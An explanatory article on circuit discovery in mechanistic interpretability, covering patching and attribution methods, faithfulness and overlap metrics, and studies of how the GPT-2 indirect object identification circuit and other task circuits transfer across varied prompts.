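# How circuits in language models change when a task is tested on more varied prompts

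## What is a circuit, and how do the prompts used to find it matter?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside such a network produce its outputs. They usually pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. They call those parts and the connections between them a circuit. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". A circuit for IOI is a small portion of the model that still produces "Mary" when researchers have disabled everything else.

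Most published circuits were found using very similar prompts. A template, which is a fixed sentence with slots for names, places and objects, can generate thousands of prompts for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but English has many other ways to say who gave what to whom. A circuit that explains the model's behaviour on one template may not explain its behaviour on others. This depends partly on the model and partly on how researchers search for circuits.

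### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it carries everything the layers pass to one another and does no processing itself.

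Two types of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head at the final "to" in the IOI sentence could put most of its weight on "Mary" and move information about that name to its own position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also known as a feedforward block, works on one position at a time and contains many neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron as a pattern detector. The neuron compares the incoming vector with a learned pattern and passes the match through a nonlinear function, which yields a single number. That number sets how much of the neuron's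 output vector is added to the stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so if the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is about twenty times as probable.

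Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum (leaving aside a rescaling step), with one contribution from every head and every MLP block. Each component's output is also available to all later components, however many layers lie between them. Each link from a component to a later one is an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate. A circuit is a subset of these components and edges. Researchers can also use a finer graph, with single neurons as the nodes, but they have to choose the level of detail before the search begins.

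### How a search for a circuit works

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier studies had followed more or less by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset that elicits it and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the network, and run many interventions to remove the parts the behaviour doesn't need.

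The dataset pairs each ordinary ("clean") prompt with a corrupted one that is nearly the same text but no longer calls for the same answer. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. For subject–verb agreement, they pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". The metric measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer. In IOI, it is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

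The pairing of prompts strongly influences which behavior the circuit explains. Both versions of the IOI sentence call for a name after "to", so a component that only helps predict that a name comes next has nearly the same output on both and scores close to zero. The search therefore finds the components that determine which of the two names the model predicts.

Scoring the edges takes the most computation. In activation patching, the direct method, researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted prompt, then measure how much the metric changes. This takes one run per edge per prompt, or over 32 million runs for a thousand prompts on GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output and permanently deletes an edge if the deletion shifts the model's output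 distribution by less than a chosen threshold. ACDC still needs a separate run for each edge it tests.

Attribution patching swaps the intervention for an estimate. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the attribution score of an edge from component u to component v is

score(u → v) = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

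The gradient is the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in v's input, and one backward pass computes it for every edge. Scoring all the edges therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair.

The price is that EAP measures the gradient at a single point. Take a made-up case in which a component outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric rises with that output up to 1 and is flat from there on. Patching the component would lower the metric by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. The variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. If the component's output climbs evenly from 0 to 3 along the way, the gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average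 is one third, and multiplying by the difference of 3 recovers the true effect of 1. (That is with very fine steps. Hanna and colleagues settled on five, which in this example would give 0.6: still a large improvement on zero.)

Each prompt pair now has its own set of scores, which researchers average, edge by edge, over the whole dataset. They then rank the edges by the absolute size of the average, because a component that pushes against the right answer is also part of the model's behaviour. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers commonly keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on prompts held back from the search. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 1–2% of the edges and at least 85% faithfulness.

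To check that target, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They run the model on a clean prompt but give each edge outside the circuit the value it has on the corrupted prompt. Some researchers instead use the edge's average value over a dataset, or zero. Zero is the riskiest choice because it can push the network into states that no real text would produce, and the model may then fail at the task even though the ablated parts had nothing to do with it.

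### Measuring faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives this ablation. Write m for the average value of the metric, G for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with every edge ablated. Then

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the right name's logit is 4 higher than the wrong name's in the full model, 3 higher in the circuit alone, and 1 lower in the fully ablated model, which has no task-specific information (so m(∅) = −1). Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, meaning the circuit recovers 80% of the gap between the fully ablated model and the full model.

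f can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not strictly a percentage. If ablation removes edges that push the model away from the right answer, the circuit can perform better than the full model. For example, m(C) = 5 gives a score of 1.2. If the circuit keeps those edges and loses the helpful ones, it can perform worse than the fully ablated model, and m(C) = −2 gives −0.2. The ratio also becomes unstable when m(G) and m(∅) are close together, because the denominator is then nearly zero.

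Faithfulness, f, is always measured on a particular set of prompts, so researchers can take a circuit they found on one variant of a task and compute its faithfulness on another. If the score stays high, the circuit transfers. The full model scores exactly 1 on any set of prompts, so high faithfulness is easy to get by keeping enough edges. The score is therefore informative only when considered together with the circuit's size.

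The other common comparison is of the circuits' edges, regardless of behaviour. The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 60, they contain 140 distinct edges between them, so the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no common edge score 0. Scores can be lower than readers might expect, since two circuits of equal size that share half their edges score only one third.

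Overlap between two circuits is symmetric, but transfer need not be. Suppose a circuit of 100 edges is contained in another of 300. Their Jaccard overlap is one third. The larger circuit may well be faithful on the prompts used to find the smaller one, while the smaller one fails on the prompts used to find the larger. Jaccard overlap also weights every edge equally, even though losing some edges would ruin the circuit and losing others would barely affect it.

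### Where the dataset enters

In this literature, a task is a human idea that researchers make specific by writing prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) informally suggests defining a task as a collection of prompts that a person could handle with a single, unified algorithm. Whether the model also handles them with a single algorithm has to be tested, but researchers usually assume it does when they average the scores.

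In this invented example, four edges have the scores below on prompts from two sentence frames, A and B. The search keeps the three edges with the largest average scores.

| Edge | Score on frame A | Score on frame B | Average, half A and half B | Average, 90% A and 10% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| q | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| s | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

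On frame A alone, the search returns p, r and s. On frame B alone, it returns q, r and s. On an even mixture, it returns p, q and r, which matches neither frame's circuit. The search misses s, even though s matters on every prompt, because its effects in the two frames have opposite signs and cancel. It includes both p and q, but the list doesn't show that they never matter on the same prompt. On the lopsided mixture, the search drops q and returns the circuit for frame A, even though one prompt in ten depends on q. Researchers choose the mixing proportions, often without much thought, and here that choice determines which edges count as part of the circuit.

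Rai and colleagues call the standard workflow hypothesis-driven because it assumes, without stating it, that one mechanism implements the task. No step checks whether the model processes all the examples in the same way. If the model doesn't, the workflow still cannot return two circuits, because it produces one averaged score per edge and therefore one ranking. Even then, the circuit it returns could in principle have high faithfulness on the pooled prompts, because a circuit that contains the parts for both frames will do well on both.

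This limit comes from the workflow. EAP and EAP-IG give a separate set of scores for each prompt pair, but averaging those scores discards the information about differences between prompts.

### Why researchers used templates

Researchers had good reasons to rely on one or a few templates, and the strongest was probably the need for corrupted prompts. Patching replaces the value at one position with the value at the corresponding position in another prompt, which is easiest when the two prompts match token for token. EAP-IG blends the two inputs position by position, so they must be equally long. A template can generate thousands of such pairs. The generator described in *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) fills slots for two names, a place and an object, uses frames that differ in the order of the names, and makes the corrupted versions by swapping or replacing names. To corrupt sentences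 from ordinary text, researchers would have to decide for each one which minimal change removes the behaviour and leaves the rest alone.

Single-token answers are also convenient because the metric compares logits at a single position, while a longer answer spans several. Rai and colleagues therefore use only single-token numbers and results in their addition prompts, as earlier studies did.

The model also has to be good at the task. If it does no better on clean prompts than on corrupted ones, there is no behaviour to localise and the denominator of f is zero. So researchers drop tasks that are too hard for the model, and sometimes individual prompts too. In one task, the model names the category a word belongs to ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). Hanna and colleagues removed every prompt for this task on which GPT-2 small favoured the right answers by less than 0.1 in probability,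 which left 198 prompts.

Conmy and colleagues point out that a clearly defined behaviour also yields a circuit that is easier to understand than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. Starting with such a behaviour is sensible, but it means the dataset's author has tried to exclude mixtures in advance, so the resulting circuit provides little evidence about how common they are. The other conveniences narrow the evidence in a similar way. Using single-token sums leaves out long numbers, and filtering for accuracy leaves out hard instances. Some datasets are less narrow, such as the agreement prompts that Hanna and colleagues used, which contain varied sentence structures.

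### What more varied prompts could do to a circuit

Suppose researchers have found a circuit on one template and then increase the dataset's breadth, the number of different variants of the task it contains. The circuit might stay faithful on the new prompts, and a fresh search on the broader dataset might return roughly the same edges. An exact match is unlikely because even repeated searches on the same template tend to differ a little. We would expect the circuit to hold in this way if the model converts different wordings into a common internal form early on and runs the same computation from there.

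Or the circuit might need more parts. The model still uses the old edges on the new prompts, but it also relies on other parts, perhaps heads that identify the giver in a passive sentence before the original circuit can operate. A compact circuit for the broad task can still exist if each new variant requires fewer extra edges than the last. If every variant adds a new set of edges, the circuit keeps growing towards the size of the whole model, and calling it a circuit stops being useful.

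The remaining possibility is that the circuit fails, meaning the model uses other edges to answer the new prompts and the old edges contribute little or nothing.

Growth and failure are easy to confuse because a circuit that lacks one indispensable edge can score as badly on new prompts as a circuit the model doesn't use on them at all. A search on the pooled prompts finds a larger circuit in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers can restore edges to the old circuit and count how many it takes before faithfulness on the new prompts recovers. They can also ablate the old circuit's own edges while the model runs on the new prompts. If the model then loses the answer, those edges were still contributing to it.

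## Does the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 survive changes in its prompts?

Researchers have studied the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small many times, so the evidence on how it responds to new prompts is unusually good. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using 15 templates, each in two versions that differ in which name comes first. The wording varies a fair amount, with some prompts opening with "After the lunch" and others describing two friends finding an object, but every prompt names the receiver once and the giver twice. Later tests mostly change that pattern or something the original analysis averaged over.

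### Twenty-six heads and a three-step algorithm

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logits of the two names, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct paths to the part they were studying. They identified 26 heads and proposed that these carry out a simple algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

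The heads were sorted into seven classes. The table uses the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it was |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Find the first "John" by another route, through "went" |
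| S-inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Read the record at the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to a name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

On this prompt, the computation begins at "went", where the previous token heads store the fact that "John" came just before. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the induction heads attend to "went" because it follows the first "John". Both groups store the position of the first "John" at the second. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject, meaning the giver) attend to the second "John" and copy that information across. This changes the name movers' queries, so they attend mostly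 to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. The negative name movers make "Mary" less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

The record could say which name is repeated or where the name first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered prompts, where one kind of information was reversed or scrambled. The results fit a simple sum:

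logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 when the information about position is correct and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 when the information about the name itself is correct, 0 when it comes from an unrelated name, and −1 when it is reversed. Reversing only the position gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model now prefers "John". Reversing only the name gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 (the measured value was 1.77), so the model still prefers "Mary". The algorithm's step of removing "John" therefore mostly makes the model ignore the name at a certain place in the sentence.

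The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. This figure is the ratio of the two logit differences, without a correction for a fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues also showed that their account of the circuit is incomplete. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, both lost roughly the same amount for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the most damaging sets found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. The 26 heads also depend on the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running. The model cannot do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

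### When both names are repeated

The algorithm fails if "Mary" also occurs twice, because removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues used this to attack the model, inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. GPT-2 small then preferred the giver's name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about the giver had no such effect. Repeating the receiver's name therefore causes more errors, as the circuit would suggest, but the algorithm doesn't explain how the model still gets more than three quarters of these prompts right.

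In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the receiver twice by adding a clause such as "Mary was happy", and their TripleIO prompts add another, such as "Mary sat on a bench". They made 200 prompts of each type and later searched for a new circuit for each type.

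| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Original circuit | Original circuit ÷ model | New circuit | Edges in new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – | 110 (original) |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 120 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 130 |

The full model performs worse with each extra "Mary", while the original circuit performs almost as well as before. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference is more than two and a half times the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this advantage to the way researchers test circuits, rather than to extraordinary robustness. They call the effect S2 hacking, after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

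Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies both its heads and the positions at which each head counts as part of the circuit. It includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other name is repeated in the original prompts. On a DoubleIO prompt, which also repeats "Mary", ablating everything outside the circuit removes those heads' output at the second "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then receive a repetition signal only for "John", which is always the wrong answer, so they suppress "John" and the name movers copy "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the hard part of the task, which is to decide which of the two repeated names to suppress.

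The attention patterns support this. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 respond about equally to the two repeated names. S-inhibition head 8.6 then splits its attention about evenly between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, all four heads favour "John", and head 8.6 attends to it more than twice as much as to "Mary". Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" in the full model too, which is probably a large part of why the model still tends to answer correctly.

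Nainani and colleagues restored some of the ablated paths to find out what the full model does. Adding the paths from the second "Mary" to the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads required ten edges, and a third "Mary" required ten more. These edges carry the signal that suppresses "Mary", so they make the circuit worse at the task. They also make it more faithful, because the same signal lowers the full model's performance. Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original path-by-path search on the new prompts and found no other heads with a substantial effect. The new circuits contain all 26 original heads and all 110 original edges, so the edge overlaps are 110/120 (92%) and 110/130 (85%).

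Nainani and colleagues consider this strong generalisation. The evidence for the heads is good, because the search covered every head in the model and could have found new ones. However, the original circuit does not transfer in the ordinary sense. Its score of 2.59 is as clear a failure of faithfulness as a low score would be, and checking only whether the circuit still got the answer right would have missed it. The change is closer to growth, because the old parts remain in use.

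The overlap percentages depend heavily on how one counts. The ten extra edges run through heads already in the circuit and carry the same kind of information from a different word. They would probably not count as new in a graph that has one edge between two components regardless of position, like the one Hanna and colleagues used. If one counts each head separately at each position, as Wang and colleagues did when they put the circuit at 1.1% of the model, the DoubleIO circuit has new nodes too, and the node overlap falls below 100%. The new circuits also recover less of the model's logit difference than the original did, a little under 80% compared with 90% on the original prompts.

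These results count most against the three-step algorithm. The model uses the same heads on prompts where the algorithm gives no answer, so the algorithm cannot fully describe what they compute. Nainani and colleagues found one clue to the missing rule but left the rest of the mechanism for later work. Both the model and the new DoubleIO circuit do better when the receiver is the first person named, and previous token head 2.2 attends much more to whichever name comes first.

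An informal experiment from 2026 suggests that the role of the repeated name also matters. In its prompts, the two people went either to "Mary Park", which repeats Mary's name, or to a neutral place such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs of prompts, the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average with "Mary Park". The drops were about 1.4 on DoubleIO and 2.3 in Wang and colleagues' attack, where the second "Mary" is the subject of her own clause or sentence, but the templates differ, so this is a loose comparison. The duplicate token heads responded to the "Mary" in the park's name about as strongly as to a repeated giver, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". If this result holds up, detecting a repeated name is not enough to suppress it, and some further information determines which repetition the S-inhibition heads attend to. The experiment measured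 only outputs and attention patterns, with no ablations, so it cannot show what that information is.

All of these variants keep the final clause of the original prompts and add a mention of one name, so they are a mild test of breadth. Circuits do not transfer between some other IOI variants.

### Failures on ordinary prompts

A circuit can also fail on some of the prompts it was supposed to explain even when its average score is good. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the IOI circuit and two other published circuits do worst. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter of a Python function its documentation should describe next.

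For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they replaced the values of everything outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical, and grows large when the circuit gives very little probability to words that the full model gives high probability. It covers the whole vocabulary, so it is a stricter test than comparing two names.

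In the original IOI data, the two prompts of a pair share the same place and object and differ only in the names. The main experiment dropped this restriction, but they also ran a milder version that kept it.

| Circuit | Mean, any pairing | Worst, any pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Worst, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
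| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, the IOI circuit does badly on almost all pairs, and half of them score above 5.12. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test by arguing that Wang and colleagues' explanation never mentions the place or the object, so scrambling them should make no difference. That is a fair criticism if the explanation is supposed to cover everything the model predicts, but Wang and colleagues selected the heads for their effect on the choice between two names. In the worst cases with free pairing, the circuit's top prediction is usually "them", which is a sensible continuation of a corrupted prompt in which a third person gives something to the first two. Parts of the model outside the circuit evidently help determine whether a name or a pronoun should come next, which the circuit was not meant to explain.

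The circuit's failures on the matched pairs are harder to excuse. It does well on most of these pairs, with a median score of 0.42, but one in a hundred scores above 2.49. In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit predicts the giver instead of the recipient, which is the mistake it is supposed to prevent. After "Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house", for example, the full model completes "Jacob gave a necklace to" with "Stephen", while the circuit strongly prefers "Jacob". A circuit can therefore have an average faithfulness of 87% and still predict the wrong name on a small share of prompts.

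The worst inputs often involve a romantic object. The dataset has only eight objects, and when uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the extreme scores for each, "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly. They suggest that some part of the model outside the circuit becomes active only in romantic contexts. This is plausible, but they did not look for such a part, and the pattern has exceptions. With free pairing, the single worst pair is about a basketball, as are three others in the worst ten. The four involving a kiss all use the same clean prompt, about Erica and Justin, so they amount to one example with four different corruptions. Among the matched pairs, eight of the worst ten have a kiss, a necklace or a ring, but all ten also use the phrase "had a lot of fun at the", so the wording may matter as much as the object.

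For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases with free pairing share one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit then tends to predict "file" even though the word doesn't appear in the clean prompt. The greater-than circuit performs much better. Even in its ten worst cases with free pairing, its top prediction is the same as the full model's. Those cases are easy to explain because they pair a clean prompt whose year is late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted prompt whose year ends in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

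### Tracing one prompt at a time

These failures may mean that GPT-2 small handles different IOI prompts in different ways, and that the published circuit mixes several mechanisms. A search that averages over prompts cannot show whether this is true. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduce ACC++, a method that traces a circuit for a single prompt using one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

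ACC++ explains why a head attends where it does. Before the softmax, the score that a head gives to looking from one token to another depends on the two tokens' vectors in the residual stream, which can be written x and y, and on a matrix built from the head's weights. A standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into pairs of directions (u, v), each with a strength σ. The score is then a sum over the pairs:

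score = Σ σ · (x · u) · (v · y)

Each pair works like a separate channel. The head attends strongly if the first token's vector has a large part along u and the second token's vector has a large part along the matching v. Since x is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score breaks down further into one contribution for each combination of an earlier component and a channel. Franco and colleagues call these contributions signals.

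ACC++ uses integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does, to estimate how much each signal adds to the attention on the chosen token. It removes signals, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold, and keeps the removed signals as edges of the circuit. It does the same for the signals in y. It starts with the heads that directly affect the answer, then traces their signals back through the model to the components that sent them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

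ACC++ circuits differ somewhat from Wang and colleagues' circuit. An ACC++ circuit's edges are those that account for the heads' attention, and the circuit doesn't have to reproduce the model's answer when everything else is ablated. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLP blocks, so it can record that a block sent a signal but not what caused it. But it distinguishes two prompts on which the same component sends different information to the same head, which a list of components and edges would not.

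Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, keeping only those that the model answered correctly. They computed the Jaccard overlap between each pair of circuits, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same channel, and grouped the most similar circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits separated cleanly into two clusters by name order, one for prompts where the receiver comes first, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and one for prompts where the giver comes first. Wording made no clear difference within either cluster. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits instead formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. The kind of variation that changes a circuit therefore depends on the model as well as the task, so a dataset broad enough to expose the differences in one model may miss them in another.

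The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many signals. Head 9.9, one of Wang and colleagues' three name movers, has the same role in both, but the signals that direct its attention differ markedly. Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each cluster, using signal labels written by a language model. When the receiver is named second, as Kelly is in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 connects the two. A receiver who is named first can't be picked out this way, and head 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

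The labels are the weakest part of this evidence. In an automated check, the label fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. But the split by name order doesn't depend on the labels, and it agrees with earlier work. Wang and colleagues could reverse the model's answer by giving the S-inhibition heads position information from a prompt with the names swapped, and Nainani and colleagues found that name order affects both head 2.2 and the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders to get a single circuit, which has the right name movers but doesn't show that one of them receives different signals depending on the order.

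Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. ACC++ confirmed earlier research showing that models can use the same components for an IOI prompt and its translation, but the signals were only partly shared. Circuits grouped first by template structure, whatever the language, and then by language within each group. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed more than the others. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits rose with standard measures of how far apart the languages are, with correlations of 0.83 for syntax and 0.88 for ancestry. The correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. This is very little data, because each of the four languages appears in three of the six pairs, so a single unusual language could produce much of the pattern. There is stronger evidence that components carry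 over better than signals, because the same thing happened within English when only the order of the names changed.

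## How often does a circuit found on one version of a task work on another?

The IOI experiments mostly concern one task in one small model. Rai and colleagues tested four tasks (IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion) in three models (GPT-2 small and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). An entity-binding prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks about one box. For example, the correct next word after "The cup is in box M, the hat is in box T. Box M contains the" is "cup". A sequence-completion prompt repeats a list of names and stops just before the last one.

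They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the prompt's complexity, syntax or domain (the kind of words that fill the slots).

| Task | Complexity | Syntax | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Two people, three people, or two people and a filler sentence | Receiver first, giver first, or passive | "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names |
| Entity binding | Lists of two to eight objects | Which of eight objects the prompt asks about; full stops instead of commas | Boxes with colours instead of letters |
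| Addition | Two or three numbers | Three wordings of a question in English | "10 + 50 =" or a question in English |
| Sequence completion | Patterns of two, three or four names | – | – |

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges, which is about 1,600 edges in GPT-2 small and about 50,000 in the larger models. They then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from each of the other variants on the same axis. Staying on one axis let them trace a failure to one kind of change.

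### What counts as a failed transfer

Some variants are harder to capture with 5% of the edges than others, so a low score on new prompts doesn't by itself mean that a circuit has failed to transfer. Rai and colleagues therefore compared each transferred circuit with the circuit they had found on the new prompts directly. For a circuit from variant i on the prompts of variant j,

shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

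They counted a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeded a noise floor. To estimate the floor, they drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and measured how much the faithfulness of that variant's own circuit differed between the two. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. For each pair of variants, they used the larger floor. The median floor was 0.056 and the largest was 0.219. They dropped one pair because Qwen's full model and fully ablated model scored almost the same on one of its variants, which put the floor at about 1.2.

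| Task | Pairs tested | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transfer both ways in fewer than a third of the pairs, but this figure mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Among the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways. In Llama, 26 of 66 pairs transfer both ways, compared with only 14 of 60 in Qwen. GPT-2 small contributes ten pairs because it can't do addition or entity binding well enough, and only Llama could be tested on addition.

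Addition circuits transfer better than the table suggests. No circuit scores below 0.90 on any addition variant, and no transferred circuit falls short by more than about 0.03. The only reason two pairs count as one-way is that the noise floors for this task are so low. But these variants are easy because every number is a single token, and circuits may transfer less well when the numbers are longer.

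The noise floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search, which can return a somewhat different circuit when it runs on different prompts from the same variant. The test also counts only shortfalls as failures, so a circuit that greatly overshoots the full model passes. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, nearly doubling the model's behaviour, yet this counts as a successful transfer. The 43 two-way transfers are therefore a generous count if transfer means staying close to the full model.

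### What a one-way transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for the 86 one-way pairs. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. For example, a circuit for long lists might contain everything the model needs for short ones. Or the model may handle the two variants with different mechanisms that share some parts.

In the full results, some pairs seem to work in only one direction because one of the two circuits is poor. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. It scores between 0.40 and 0.82 on lists of other lengths, so its score drops by at most 0.01. It still counts as failing on all of them, because the circuits found on those lengths score at least 0.73 on their own prompts. Every other circuit also beats it on lists of three. All six pairs that include this variant therefore count as one-way, probably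 because of one weak circuit rather than six differences in mechanism.

The result for name order in IOI is more convincing. Rai and colleagues repeated some searches in GPT-2 small with direct activation patching, which doesn't rely on gradients. The circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.93 on receiver-first prompts, slightly better than the 0.87 of the circuit found on those prompts. The receiver-first circuit scored only 0.54 on giver-first prompts, where the giver-first circuit scored 0.94. Both circuits work well on the prompts they were found on, so a poor search can't explain the asymmetry. The asymmetry also fits the split by name order that Franco and colleagues found with a different method.

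Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that fail in both directions the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs come from switching names to letters in IOI, which fails in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit scores 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Direct activation patching gives the same pattern. However, the letter variant changes more than the vocabulary. "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person" uses the word "Person" four times and ends on it, so it has much more repetition for heads that respond to repeated words.

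Another of the seven is in Llama, between IOI prompts with three people and IOI prompts with a filler sentence. The remaining three involve the last object in an entity-binding list.

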